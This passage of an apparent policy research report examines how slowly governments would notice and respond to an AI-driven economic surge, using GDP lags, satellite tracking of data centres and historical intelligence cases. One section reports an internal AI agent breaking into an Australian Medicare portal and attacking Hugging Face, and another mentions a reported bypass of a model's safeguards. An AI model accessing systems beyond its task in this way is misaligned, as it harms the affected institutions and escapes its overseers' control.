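Several other measures come out before GDP, including nowcasts, which estimate growth in the current quarter from the monthly data published so far. On 26 August 2026, the Atlanta Federal Reserve's GDPNow model estimated third-quarter growth at 4.6% (InsuranceNewsNet, *LATEST THIRD-QUARTER GDP GROWTH ESTIMATE 4.6 PERCENT WED, 26 AUG 2026*, 2026). This was closer to the later figure of 4.3% than the first official estimate of 3.4%, which came out two months after the nowcast. One success doesn't show that nowcasts are generally more accurate, and GDPNow uses a method similar to BEA's, so it misses many of the same things.

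The Federal Reserve publishes industrial production, which covers factories, mines and utilities, around the middle of the following month. It would show a surge in physical output sooner than GDP would. But statisticians estimate some industries' output from hours worked, and those estimates would become misleading as robots replaced workers.

Electricity data are available sooner still, because American grid operators report demand every hour. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years after AGI arrives and again in the next two. The first doubling works out to about 19% growth a year, compared with a few percent recently, so the change should be apparent within a year or so. The early months would be harder to interpret, because data centres and cold winters also raise demand.

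The United States publishes its trade figures about five weeks after the month ends. South Korea publishes its exports for a month on the first day of the next, and gives partial counts for the first ten and twenty days. Both countries record a trade, so a rival can track the surging country's purchases of chips and machine tools in the sellers' statistics. This works best early in a surge, because imports could level off while output kept growing once the automated sector made its own machines.

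### How long recognition takes

Officials also have to accept a figure once it is published. The dating of American recessions gives a rough measure of how long this can take. Recessions are dated by a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organisation. For the six recessions that began between 1980 and 2020, the committee announced the start 4 to 12 months after it happened and the end 8 to 21 months after. It announced in December 1992 that the 1990–91 recession had ended in March 1991.

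If output doubled every year, it would grow 1.6-fold in 8 months and 3.4-fold in 21. The comparison probably exaggerates the delay, since the committee has no reason to hurry and usually has to identify changes of only a few percentage points. In 2020, Congress passed a large relief package in March, over two months before the committee confirmed that a recession had begun. That recession began unusually abruptly, and the committee announced its start after four months, faster than for any other recession.

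Still, a large change did not always bring fast agreement. The economy rebounded at an annual rate of more than 30% in the summer of 2020, but the committee took 15 months to declare that the recession had ended in April. It had to decide whether the recovery would last. A rival facing one quarter of extraordinary growth would similarly have to decide whether it was seeing a surge or a one-time jump.

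### A small sector in a large economy

Even prompt and accurate GDP figures can miss a surge that starts in a small part of the economy. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of GDP (roughly $30 billion a year in the United States) and doubles every six months, while the rest of the economy grows at 2% a year. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Year | Sector at year's end, as % of original GDP | Points of original GDP added | Growth of the whole economy |
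|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 19.2 | 19% |
| 5 | 102.4 | 76.8 | 59% |

For two years, the total looks ordinary. In the second year the sector adds 1.2 points to growth, about the size of an average revision to a quarterly growth rate. After five years the sector is as large as the whole economy was at the start.

Suppose a rival dismisses any quarterly growth rate below 7%, because American growth recently reached 4.3% without any explosive growth in AI. Growth first reaches 7% in the eleventh quarter, and BEA publishes that figure about 34 months after the start. By the end of that quarter, the sector has grown to 45 times its initial size, or about 4.5% of original GDP. This is its visible size, d, the size a surge must reach before a given method of observation can register it. After BEA publishes the figure, the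 rival has about 26 months before the sector matches the original economy. A rival able to track the sector's own sales would have seen them quadruple in the first year.

The example assumes that the sector's output adds to everything else. In practice it may displace other production, which would make a surge even harder to see in the total. For example, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate, fast enough to double in just over two years, while GDP grew by 3.4%. Home building shrank as data centres crowded it out, and imports of AI-related goods such as chips rose sharply.

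GDP measures domestic production, so accountants subtract imports. When an American company buys foreign chips for a data centre, investment and imports both rise, so GDP hardly changes. ColoradoBiz reports that economists disagree about how much AI contributed to growth in 2025, largely because they treat imported equipment differently. The article predicts years of dispute and warns that leaders may pick whichever numbers suit them. A government that didn't want to believe in a rival's surge could likewise pick the numbers that hid it.

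### What GDP would miss

Ordinary statistical noise matters less when growth is faster. A revision of 1.2 points is 40% of a 3% growth rate but just over 1% of a 100% growth rate. Revisions would probably also get larger in a surge, since Fixler and colleagues find that first estimates were least reliable around abrupt changes such as the start of the Covid pandemic. But revisions would have to become very large to make an economy that doubled every year look normal.

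Errors in what GDP counts are more serious, because they could grow with the surge. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index. In the earlier example, factories made ten times as many drones at a tenth of the price, so sales stayed the same. If drones accounted for 1% of spending, total output would be 9% higher at the old prices. American statisticians keep updating the weights they give each product, so if the price fell gradually, measured real GDP would rise by about 2.3% (0.01 × ln 10). If the price index didn't reflect the fall, measured output wouldn't rise.

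The 2.3% figure correctly reflects how much less buyers value each additional unit as the product becomes abundant, which is reasonable for measuring living standards but not for counting weapons.

New products are harder to measure because a price index compares the same item at two dates. If statisticians add a new kind of robot to the index only after two years, they miss any price change before then. Existing services can be difficult too. BEA explains in its preview that it stopped trusting unpublished price data for legal services after the data began to move erratically. For portfolio management and investment advice, it now uses a payroll survey of the industry to estimate the quantity of services. If the survey series follows staffing, a firm that replaced half its advisers with AI and served twice as many clients could appear to be producing less.

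Much AI output is never sold. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the American accounts have no separate line for AI. According to New Space Economy's (2026) summary of BEA's research, AI enters GDP through existing categories, including software, research, semiconductors and the inputs that businesses buy from each other. GDP doesn't count those business inputs separately, so a law firm's payments for an AI service count only as part of what its clients pay.

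Companies also make products for their own use, such as software, which national accountants usually value at what it cost to produce. If AI agents wrote ten times as much code for the same money, recorded investment could stay the same unless the price index captured the improvement. Data that firms collect for their own use present a similar problem. According to BEA's *Research Spotlights*, counting such data as an asset, as new recommendations propose, would raise measured average growth between 2002 and 2024. An automated robot factory that kept its robots to build more factories would also be hard to measure. Its expansion should count as investment, but without a sale, statisticians would have to estimate its value.

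Highfill and Samuels estimate AI's effects indirectly from the industry accounts. They find that it raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results are less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, Jarmin, a Census Bureau official, cites evidence that productivity at American manufacturers followed a J-curve as they adopted AI, first falling and then rising. Jarmin says that statisticians weren't ready for the computer boom of the 1990s but can now measure such changes closer to real time than ever before. That is more encouraging for a surge that unfolds over a decade than for one that moves faster than a three-year-old business survey can track.

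### When the surging state controls the statistics

All of these delays are for a country that is trying to publish accurate figures. In a contest for military advantage, a surging country might conceal its growth so that rivals don't react, or exaggerate it to intimidate them. Its rivals would have to consider these motives when interpreting its figures.

A government can hide a surge from rivals without falsifying data by delaying a release, merging a sensitive industry into a broader category or ending a series. China postponed its GDP figures for the third quarter of 2022 during a Communist Party congress. In August 2023, it suspended its youth unemployment rate after the rate reached a record high, then resumed publication months later with a new definition. In the United States, BEA also ended some detailed statistics on foreign-owned companies in late 2025, including research and development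 data, as part of what it called streamlining. That change was small and BEA announced it openly, but a government trying to hide a surge could give the same explanation.

Outsiders can check official GDP figures against other data. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made", according to a leaked diplomatic cable. He said he followed electricity use, rail freight and bank lending in his own province instead. But most of those figures also come from the state. The only evidence outside its control is other countries' trade records and what rivals can see by satellite or learn from covert sources.

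The danger that a government will hide a surge is greatest early on. In the second year of the example above, a government could publish growth of 2% instead of 3.2%, and the gap would be no larger than an ordinary revision. By the fourth year, growth of 19% would be hard to hide from trading partners and foreign companies.

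## How late would intelligence agencies recognise a surge?

A government that distrusts a rival's statistics has to gather its own evidence. It may get some before the growth begins, because new factories and data centres take months or years to build and satellites can photograph the construction. But a laboratory that improves its AI systems without building anything new may give outsiders no sign until it releases a product. How late an intelligence agency recognises a surge therefore depends mostly on which kind of growth comes first.

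### Four steps to recognition

Recognising a surge takes four steps. The surge must leave a sign that outsiders could observe, such as cleared land. Someone must record it, for instance by photographing the site. Analysts must work out what it means, and senior officials must then believe them. The detection lag lasts until all four steps are complete, so it continues if officials reject a correct report.

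Construction could give an agency evidence of a surge before the new output exists, which a GDP figure cannot do. The largest American data centres take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt of power capacity, enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Factories may give less warning, since fast Chinese builders can finish one in under a year.

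Collecting evidence of a surge can take only days. Epoch AI reports that low-resolution satellite images are available roughly every three days, although clouds can hide the ground. High-resolution images are available only sporadically. If output doubled every six months, it would grow by about 1% in three days. Finding where to look is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually learn of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or social media, and then search the images. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county, found freshly cleared land and compared its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

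Analysis begins with equipment that is hard to put indoors. AI data centres need large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, and together these distinguish them from warehouses. Epoch AI then estimates the power that the computers draw:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The method can produce very inaccurate estimates if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for its size, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

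If a site doubles in size every T months, an estimate that is off by a factor of f matches the site's size T × log₂ f months earlier or later. Epoch AI finds that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is about three months of growth for a site that doubles every six months. Uncertainty about when a building started operating adds to this error in timing. Where images and documents don't settle the date, Epoch AI assumes that the building started operating 150 days after its roof was finished.

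### A Chinese data centre seen from above

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test because it is outside the United States, where companies must file detailed building permits. Builders began clearing the land on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the first building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch's analysts inferred this from the finished structure and from coloured smears on the cooling fans, which appear when a fan is turning as the satellite takes its picture. For another building, they also used the cars parked outside as evidence.

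By August 2026 the site's computing capacity had grown from the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 81,000, which works out to a doubling about every seven months. The newest image dated from 20 August, and Epoch AI last updated its page on 6 November. At that pace, capacity would have grown by about 30% in those eleven weeks. A government with its own satellites and a large staff should have a shorter delay than a research institute that buys its images.

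The images also showed a further building under construction in August 2026, 18 months before Epoch AI expects it to start operating. Journalists can provide similar warning. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg had reported on the site since the summer of 2026. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer behind the project, has not confirmed it.

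Coverage is a bigger weakness than delay. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. It acknowledges that the database could miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of the total. The method's detection threshold is therefore around 100 megawatts per site, which reveals little about the size of the country's whole programme. Ten sites of 90 megawatts would have almost the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that other public listings vary in completeness and accuracy, so they don't reliably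 fill the gap.

### How long past discoveries took

Governments have had to detect secret weapons programmes before, and the public dates of several cases show which of the four steps took longest.

| Case | Event | First evidence | Official acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test | 29 August 1949 | Air sample, 3 September 1949 | President Truman's announcement, 23 September 1949 |
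| Soviet missiles in Cuba | First arrivals, September 1962 | Photographs, 14 October 1962 | President Kennedy's briefing, 16 October 1962 |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment site | Construction from about 2000 | Exile group's public statement, August 2002 | Visit by UN inspectors, February 2003 |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site | Construction from about 2006 | Date not public | American, British and French announcement, 25 September 2009 |
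| DeepSeek-R1 | Release, 20 January 2025 | Same day, after a preview in November 2024 | President Trump's "wake-up call" remark, 27 January 2025 |

Five days after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, an American weather aircraft brought back radioactive dust from the explosion, trapped in a paper filter. Officials took almost three more weeks to accept that the Soviets had the bomb. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, some senior officials would not believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended until they saw further evidence. On 20 September, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

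In Cuba, gathering evidence caused most of the delay. American officials had restricted spy flights over the island for about five weeks, partly because they feared that Soviet missiles would shoot a plane down. Once a flight had photographed the sites, analysts identified the weapons within a day and Kennedy heard the next morning. Expectations also played a part, as a formal intelligence estimate in September had judged that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) traces intelligence failures to similar causes: analysts have limited time and data, and can be attached to their existing view of the world. It adds that analysts may not know that a useful source exists.

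The Iranian sites took years to become public. The dates of disclosure set only an upper limit on the detection lag, because American officials said in 2009 that they had known about Fordow for several years. The cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude programmes that were never found.

If output doubled every six months, it would grow by 10% in the 25 days between the Soviet test and Truman's announcement, and 64-fold in the three years between the start of work at Fordow and the public announcement. An industry that grew 64-fold could hardly stay hidden the way a tunnel in a mountain did. Fordow is therefore a poor guide to how late agencies would recognise a full industrial surge, though a better guide to how late they would recognise one important facility.

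### Progress inside a laboratory

The outside of a data centre shows little about what its chips are doing. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site, or how much of it, because firms keep many rental agreements secret. If a developer switched half its chips from serving customers to running automated AI research, the cooling units and generators would look the same the next day.

Better algorithms are even harder to observe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises this problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Rivals would have to notice a bid before they could sabotage it, and whether sabotage could then work in time is disputed. Advocates of MAIM concentrate on computing power, chips and data centres. The essay argues that new algorithms,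 new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter equally, and progress in these need not involve more chips.

A rival that counted only chips could underestimate a country's effective computing power. Suppose the country's stock of chips doubles every seven months, the rate at which the record for a single site has grown since August 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Suppose also that better algorithms double what each chip can do every year. Over a year, the rival would record 3.3-fold growth while effective computing power grew 6.6-fold. After two years, its estimate would be too low by a factor of four. If AI systems took over software research and better algorithms doubled what each chip can do every three months, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 16 after one year.

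DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of such a surprise. DeepSeek developed the model with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than comparable American models required, and its developers credited better algorithms for part of the saving. According to a report in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cited by AI Frontiers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American developers. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no warning.

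That inference may be too strong, because agencies can issue warnings that senior officials don't read. DeepSeek had also released a preview of R1 on a public website in November 2024, two months before the full version, so anyone could have tried it during that time. Trump's remark came a week after the full release, on the day that American technology shares fell sharply, and officials may have needed the market's reaction to see the model's importance. R1 was one product rather than a surge in national output, though, so a week's delay is weak evidence of how long officials would take to accept something as unfamiliar as explosive growth.

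AI Frontiers suggests that China may find it easier to observe American AI development than the reverse, because security at American laboratories has been lax and China's political system gives its counterintelligence services more freedom. However, leading Chinese developers increasingly publish their models, which anyone can then test. Internal models, like those METR examined at Anthropic, would still remain hidden. Dispersed development also makes observation harder. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on advanced models, many of them spread over several sites, and an agency that infiltrated one laboratory would learn little about the others.

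The Modern War Institute doubts that advanced AI will have any equivalent of the 1949 air filters. Scientists knew what radioactive dust from a bomb looked like, but there is no agreed test for when AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly. Governments may accept only gradually that this has happened, particularly if the systems don't resemble human intelligence. The institute also notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, so even very powerful AI may not change the balance of power overnight. That would give a rival more time to respond to a build-up of conventional forces than to a cyberattack.

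### What the Medicare breach revealed about delay

In 2026 OpenAI was slow to learn what one of its own AI agents had done. It had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. This was a security incident, not a case of economic growth, but it left a rare dated record of how evidence about an AI system's behaviour moved from a laboratory to a government.

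Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June. It was already early morning on 19 June in Australia, so the counts below are one day shorter by Australian dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled the timeline of later steps from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 18 June |
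|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | Australians learned of it from the prime minister | 98 |

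OpenAI had complete access to its own records and still took up to 55 days to find the breach of an Australian government health portal. It was searching billions of agent runs, in a review that it began only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Hugging Face noticed that earlier attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Australia's systems did not detect the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why.

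Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and several government bodies that handle cyber security and AI safety learned of the breach only after nine days. OpenAI later apologised and conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

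If output had doubled every six months, it would have grown by about 40% in the 93 days before the prime minister's office heard about the breach. With a three-month doubling time, it would have doubled. Ministers described the breach as relatively minor, and signs of a national surge would presumably travel faster than a report of a flaw in an old statistics portal. But OpenAI was trying to inform Australia, and a rival state would have no such help, so detection could also take longer. An agency with a spy inside the company would have learned little before August, because the company's own security team hadn't yet documented the breach. Australia has since agreed to consider time limits for reporting such incidents, but *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no binding rule so far.

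### Early warning and false alarms

An agency can always shorten its detection lag by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. AI Frontiers gives examples of a false alarm and a missed advance. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was in fact preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China took a decisive lead.

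Illustrative figures show the size of the trade-off. Suppose that in any given quarter there is a 2% chance that a surge is under way. An indicator, such as a jump in chip purchases, appears in 90% of quarters with a surge and in 10% of quarters without one. If the indicator appears once, the chance that the surge is real is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

Most alarms would be false, because quarters without a surge are much more common than quarters with one. An agency could wait for the indicator to appear two or three quarters in a row, but the rival's output would keep growing in the meantime. The table assumes that output doubles every six months and that the readings are independent.

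| Readings required | Chance that the surge is real | Real surges that pass the test | Growth in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 90% | 1.4-fold |
| Two in a row | 62% | 81% | 2-fold |
| Three in a row | 94% | 73% | 2.8-fold |

If the agency acted on a single reading, it would raise a false alarm about every two and a half years. After several of these, ministers would probably stop believing its warnings, and the time saved in collection would be lost. Requiring three readings nearly eliminates false alarms, but it takes another six months and misses more than a quarter of real surges on the first attempt.

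Readings are rarely independent. If China were building a cloud service, chip purchases would stay high for several quarters, and each quarter's figure would seem to confirm the same false alarm. A different kind of evidence, such as power use or a source inside a laboratory, would add more than another reading of the same indicator. Deception makes the evidence harder to interpret. Russia and Ukraine have both used decoys that imitate the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real weapons, and the Modern War Institute expects advanced AI to make it possible to insert fake images into a satellite feed.

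How much evidence a government should require before responding depends on the harm each error would do. If a missed surge would do harm M and a needless response harm F, responding makes sense once the probability of a surge exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss would be ten times as harmful, the threshold is 9%, and one reading is enough. If the needless response would be ten times as harmful, because it might start a war, the threshold is 91% and the government needs three readings. AI Frontiers warns that fear of a sudden breakthrough would push both sides towards the lower threshold even when the response was an attack, since each would expect the other to strike first. A government could take reversible measures that do little harm, such as increasing surveillance or enlarging a stockpile, on the first reading and wait for more evidence before taking dangerous ones.

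## How long do governments take to decide and act?

Once a government accepts that a rival's output is surging, it still has to choose a response, order it and wait for it to work. Past cases suggest that this takes days or weeks when officials can use existing powers, and usually years when they need new laws, budgets or factories. If the rival's output doubled every year, it would grow by about 3% in two weeks and 32-fold in five years.

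### The economists' account of policy lags

Economists have long studied these delays because a late response to a recession can do more harm than good. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) splits the delay into the time from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. These correspond closely to detection lag, decision lag and action lag. The main difference, which doesn't change the total, is that Friedman counted the work of carrying out an order, such as printing new tax forms, as part of the delay before action, whereas this report counts it as part of the action lag.

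Friedman expected the time a government takes to act to depend on the measure. A central bank can buy bonds almost at once. Changing taxes takes considerably longer, and changing government spending takes longest, because projects need time to start even when officials have planned them in advance. He thought the order would probably reverse for how quickly the measures take effect, because spending employs people almost immediately, while bond purchases work slowly through interest rates. He admitted that much of this was conjecture.

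Friedman's quick effect from spending applies in a recession, when a new factory helps as soon as it employs builders. A rival facing a surge needs the factory's output, which may be years away. Adding industrial capacity is therefore slow both to order and to take effect.

The delay before a policy takes effect can also be hard to predict. Friedman's later research with the economist Anna Schwartz covered 18 business cycles and found that money growth peaked about 16 months before business activity on average, with a range of 6 to 29 months. Batini and Nelson (2001), in *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation*, confirmed with British and American data that monetary policy takes over a year to have its largest effect on inflation. These figures describe how households and firms react to monetary policy, so they are weak evidence of how long an arms programme takes. But the wide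 range shows why a government might misjudge the size of response it needs. If a rival's output doubled every six months, it would grow 2-fold in 6 months and about 28-fold in 29.

### Five cases

The table gives the dates for four real decisions and one hypothetical budget request. The dates for the two laws start with the first formal proposal. Lawmakers had discussed both problems earlier, so the actual delays were longer.

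| Case | Problem recognised | Decision | Effect | Recognition to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Cuba | 16 October 1962 | 22 October 1962 | 28 October 1962, Soviet agreement to withdraw missiles | 12 days |
| US order on Claude Fable 5 | By 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026, model withdrawn | Probably 3 days or less |
| CHIPS Act | June 2020 | 9 August 2022 | June 2025, first funded plant complete | 5 years |
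| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | 2 August 2026, power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| US defence budget (illustrative) | November 2026 | October 2028 | October 2030, first deliveries | About 4 years |

### Orders under existing powers

After learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and his advisers spent six days debating air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October 1962, the navy began enforcing it two days later, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The crisis lasted 13 days, but the missiles had been arriving since September. Between four and eight weeks therefore passed from the first arrival to Khrushchev's agreement, and more than half of that time was spent before the United States detected the missiles. Kennedy could act quickly partly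 because the American armed forces had already been planning for a conflict over Cuba.

The US government moved even faster against Fable 5, an Anthropic model that it temporarily put under export controls. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get permission before any foreign national used Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer because the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

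The government acted after a partner reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*. Detection, decision and action together took no more than three days if Amazon found the method after the release.

Officials could act that quickly partly because they postponed much of the argument. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government offered only verbal evidence. The company replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. The two sides negotiated while the ban was in force. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days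 after imposing them. They add that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to AI models. The White House also persuaded OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

A rival state could not copy this response directly. The order worked the same day because Anthropic is an American company and obeyed. A foreign government would have no such authority over an American laboratory, so it would have to restrict what its own companies sold to the United States. American buyers could then draw on stockpiles or look for other suppliers.

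The American restrictions on chip sales to China show how long government action can take, even under existing powers. The United States limited sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified chip that fell just inside the limits. The United States did not close that gap until October 2023. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, introduced their own controls nine and eleven months after the American ones. Even if a government issues an order within days, the order may take a year to have much of its intended effect.

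### Measures that need laws, money or factories

Senators introduced the first version of the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, in June 2020, the year a global chip shortage began. Congress authorised the subsidies in a defence law a few months later but did not provide the money, $39 billion, until August 2022, 26 months after the first bill.

The Commerce Department then had to create an office and write the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the department invited applications in February 2023, agreed on preliminary terms with a first company that December and announced the first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed. *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, says the department certified the first project, an advanced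 chip plant in Arizona, as complete in June 2025. The last projects are due to be completed in 2033.

Even this five-year lag makes the response look faster than it was, because the Arizona plant was almost certainly one that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had announced in May 2020, before the first bill. In Business Phoenix's *High-Volume Chip Producer TSMC Arizona* dates the start of high-volume production to the last quarter of 2024, while a Stanford case study, *Epilogue* (2026), puts it in early 2025, about a year late. GAO estimates that a new chip plant takes two to five years to become operational. If a company waited for the law before starting a plant, the plant would therefore open about four to seven years after the first bill.

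The promise of subsidies made some companies move sooner and others wait. The Congressional Research Service cites a working paper that found chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the subsidy programme. But GlobalFoundries reportedly held back construction plans for a New York plant until the CHIPS Act passed, and TSMC gave uncertainty about funding as one reason for delaying its second Arizona plant.

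Chip plants also faced obstacles other than money. TSMC couldn't find enough skilled workers to install equipment at its first plant. Micron postponed a New York plant from 2028 to 2030 after federal feedback on its plans to limit environmental damage, and Intel moved an Ohio plant from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand. But TSMC reportedly moved the start of production at its second Arizona plant forward from 2028 to 2027 because of orders for AI chips. A surge might shorten some building times in the same way, though companies would also compete for the same builders and equipment.

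Government records can make such a programme look further along than it is. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in direct funding, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). Of the money paid out, $7.9 billion went to Intel under a revised agreement that removed its remaining construction milestones, and about $5 billion went to all the other companies together. The department now counts all of Intel's projects as complete because the company has spent enough money, although the Ohio plant is still unfinished.

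The European Union took even longer to gain enforcement powers under its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and Parliament and the member governments completed it in May 2024, after adding rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. These rules began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand access to a model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). An investigation would take more time to change what a company did.

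Changing an existing law took much less time. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the EU had adopted them by early August 2026. However, one of their main effects was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The last of these rules will apply more than seven years after the Act was first proposed.

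The American defence budget process is slow even when nobody disputes the need. The armed services plan each year's budget well before the president sends it to Congress, usually in February, and the money becomes available in October at the earliest. Officials who accepted a new threat in November 2026 would normally be too late for the 2028 budget and would aim for the 2029 one, which starts in October 2028. Congress often misses its October deadline and passes temporary funding, which generally rules out new programmes. Even if Congress voted on time, a weapon that took two years to build would arrive about four years after officials accepted the threat. The Pentagon can move some money between programmes sooner, and Congress can pass emergency funding.

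### What shortens or lengthens the delay

A sudden attack can make even a legislature act within days. Congress approved $40 billion in emergency funding three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Bush signed the law four days later. The chip shortage was also visible, since it halted car production, but Congress took two years to fund the response. The shortage had built up gradually, and members disagreed about what else the law should contain, so the House and Senate had to reconcile different versions.

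An economic surge would probably look more like the chip shortage than like an attack. No single day would force a decision, and ministers who preferred to wait could point to overall growth figures, which might look ordinary for the first two years, as in the earlier example of a small automated sector. A shock connected to the surge, such as a damaging cyberattack, might speed up a response more than a better GDP estimate would.

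Governments sometimes decide quickly on weak evidence. The US government restricted Fable 5 on disputed evidence, and it could reverse the order within weeks with little harm to itself. A ten-year arms programme would be much harder to undo, so ministers would probably take longer to approve one.

Plans help most when officials have settled the details beforehand. But Friedman pointed out that even if new tax rates were ready in advance, officials would still need time to inform taxpayers and change procedures. His proposal avoided the recognition lag by letting taxes and benefits adjust automatically to the state of the economy. Some people want governments to agree on similar triggers for AI. Coalitions add delay because each member must decide and act separately. Japan, for example, had to make its own decision to control chipmaking equipment, even though the United States had already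 made one.

### Could AI speed up governments?

AI might shorten some of these delays by reading applications, drafting rules and comparing options. Based on the dates in the Congressional Research Service's list of CHIPS awards, the 19 companies with awards by January 2025 waited a median of five months between preliminary terms and the final award. Four that signed preliminary terms in October or November 2024 waited only 70 to 99 days, because officials finished before the administration changed in January. Their awards were relatively small, and other companies that signed at about the same time still had no final award in June 2026. Even so, the faster awards suggest that the work itself did not need five months.

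If AI had cut the 25 months between the law and the first award to two and a half months, the five years from the first bill to the first completed plant would have shrunk, at best, to a little over three years. A rival whose output doubled every year would still have grown more than eightfold in that time. Most of the remaining delay came from Congress deciding what to fund and from companies building the plants.

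*The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* found that advances in information processing had not substantially shortened the delay before monetary policy affected inflation. But that delay depends mostly on how quickly households and businesses respond, so the finding is weaker evidence about how much AI could speed up a ministry.

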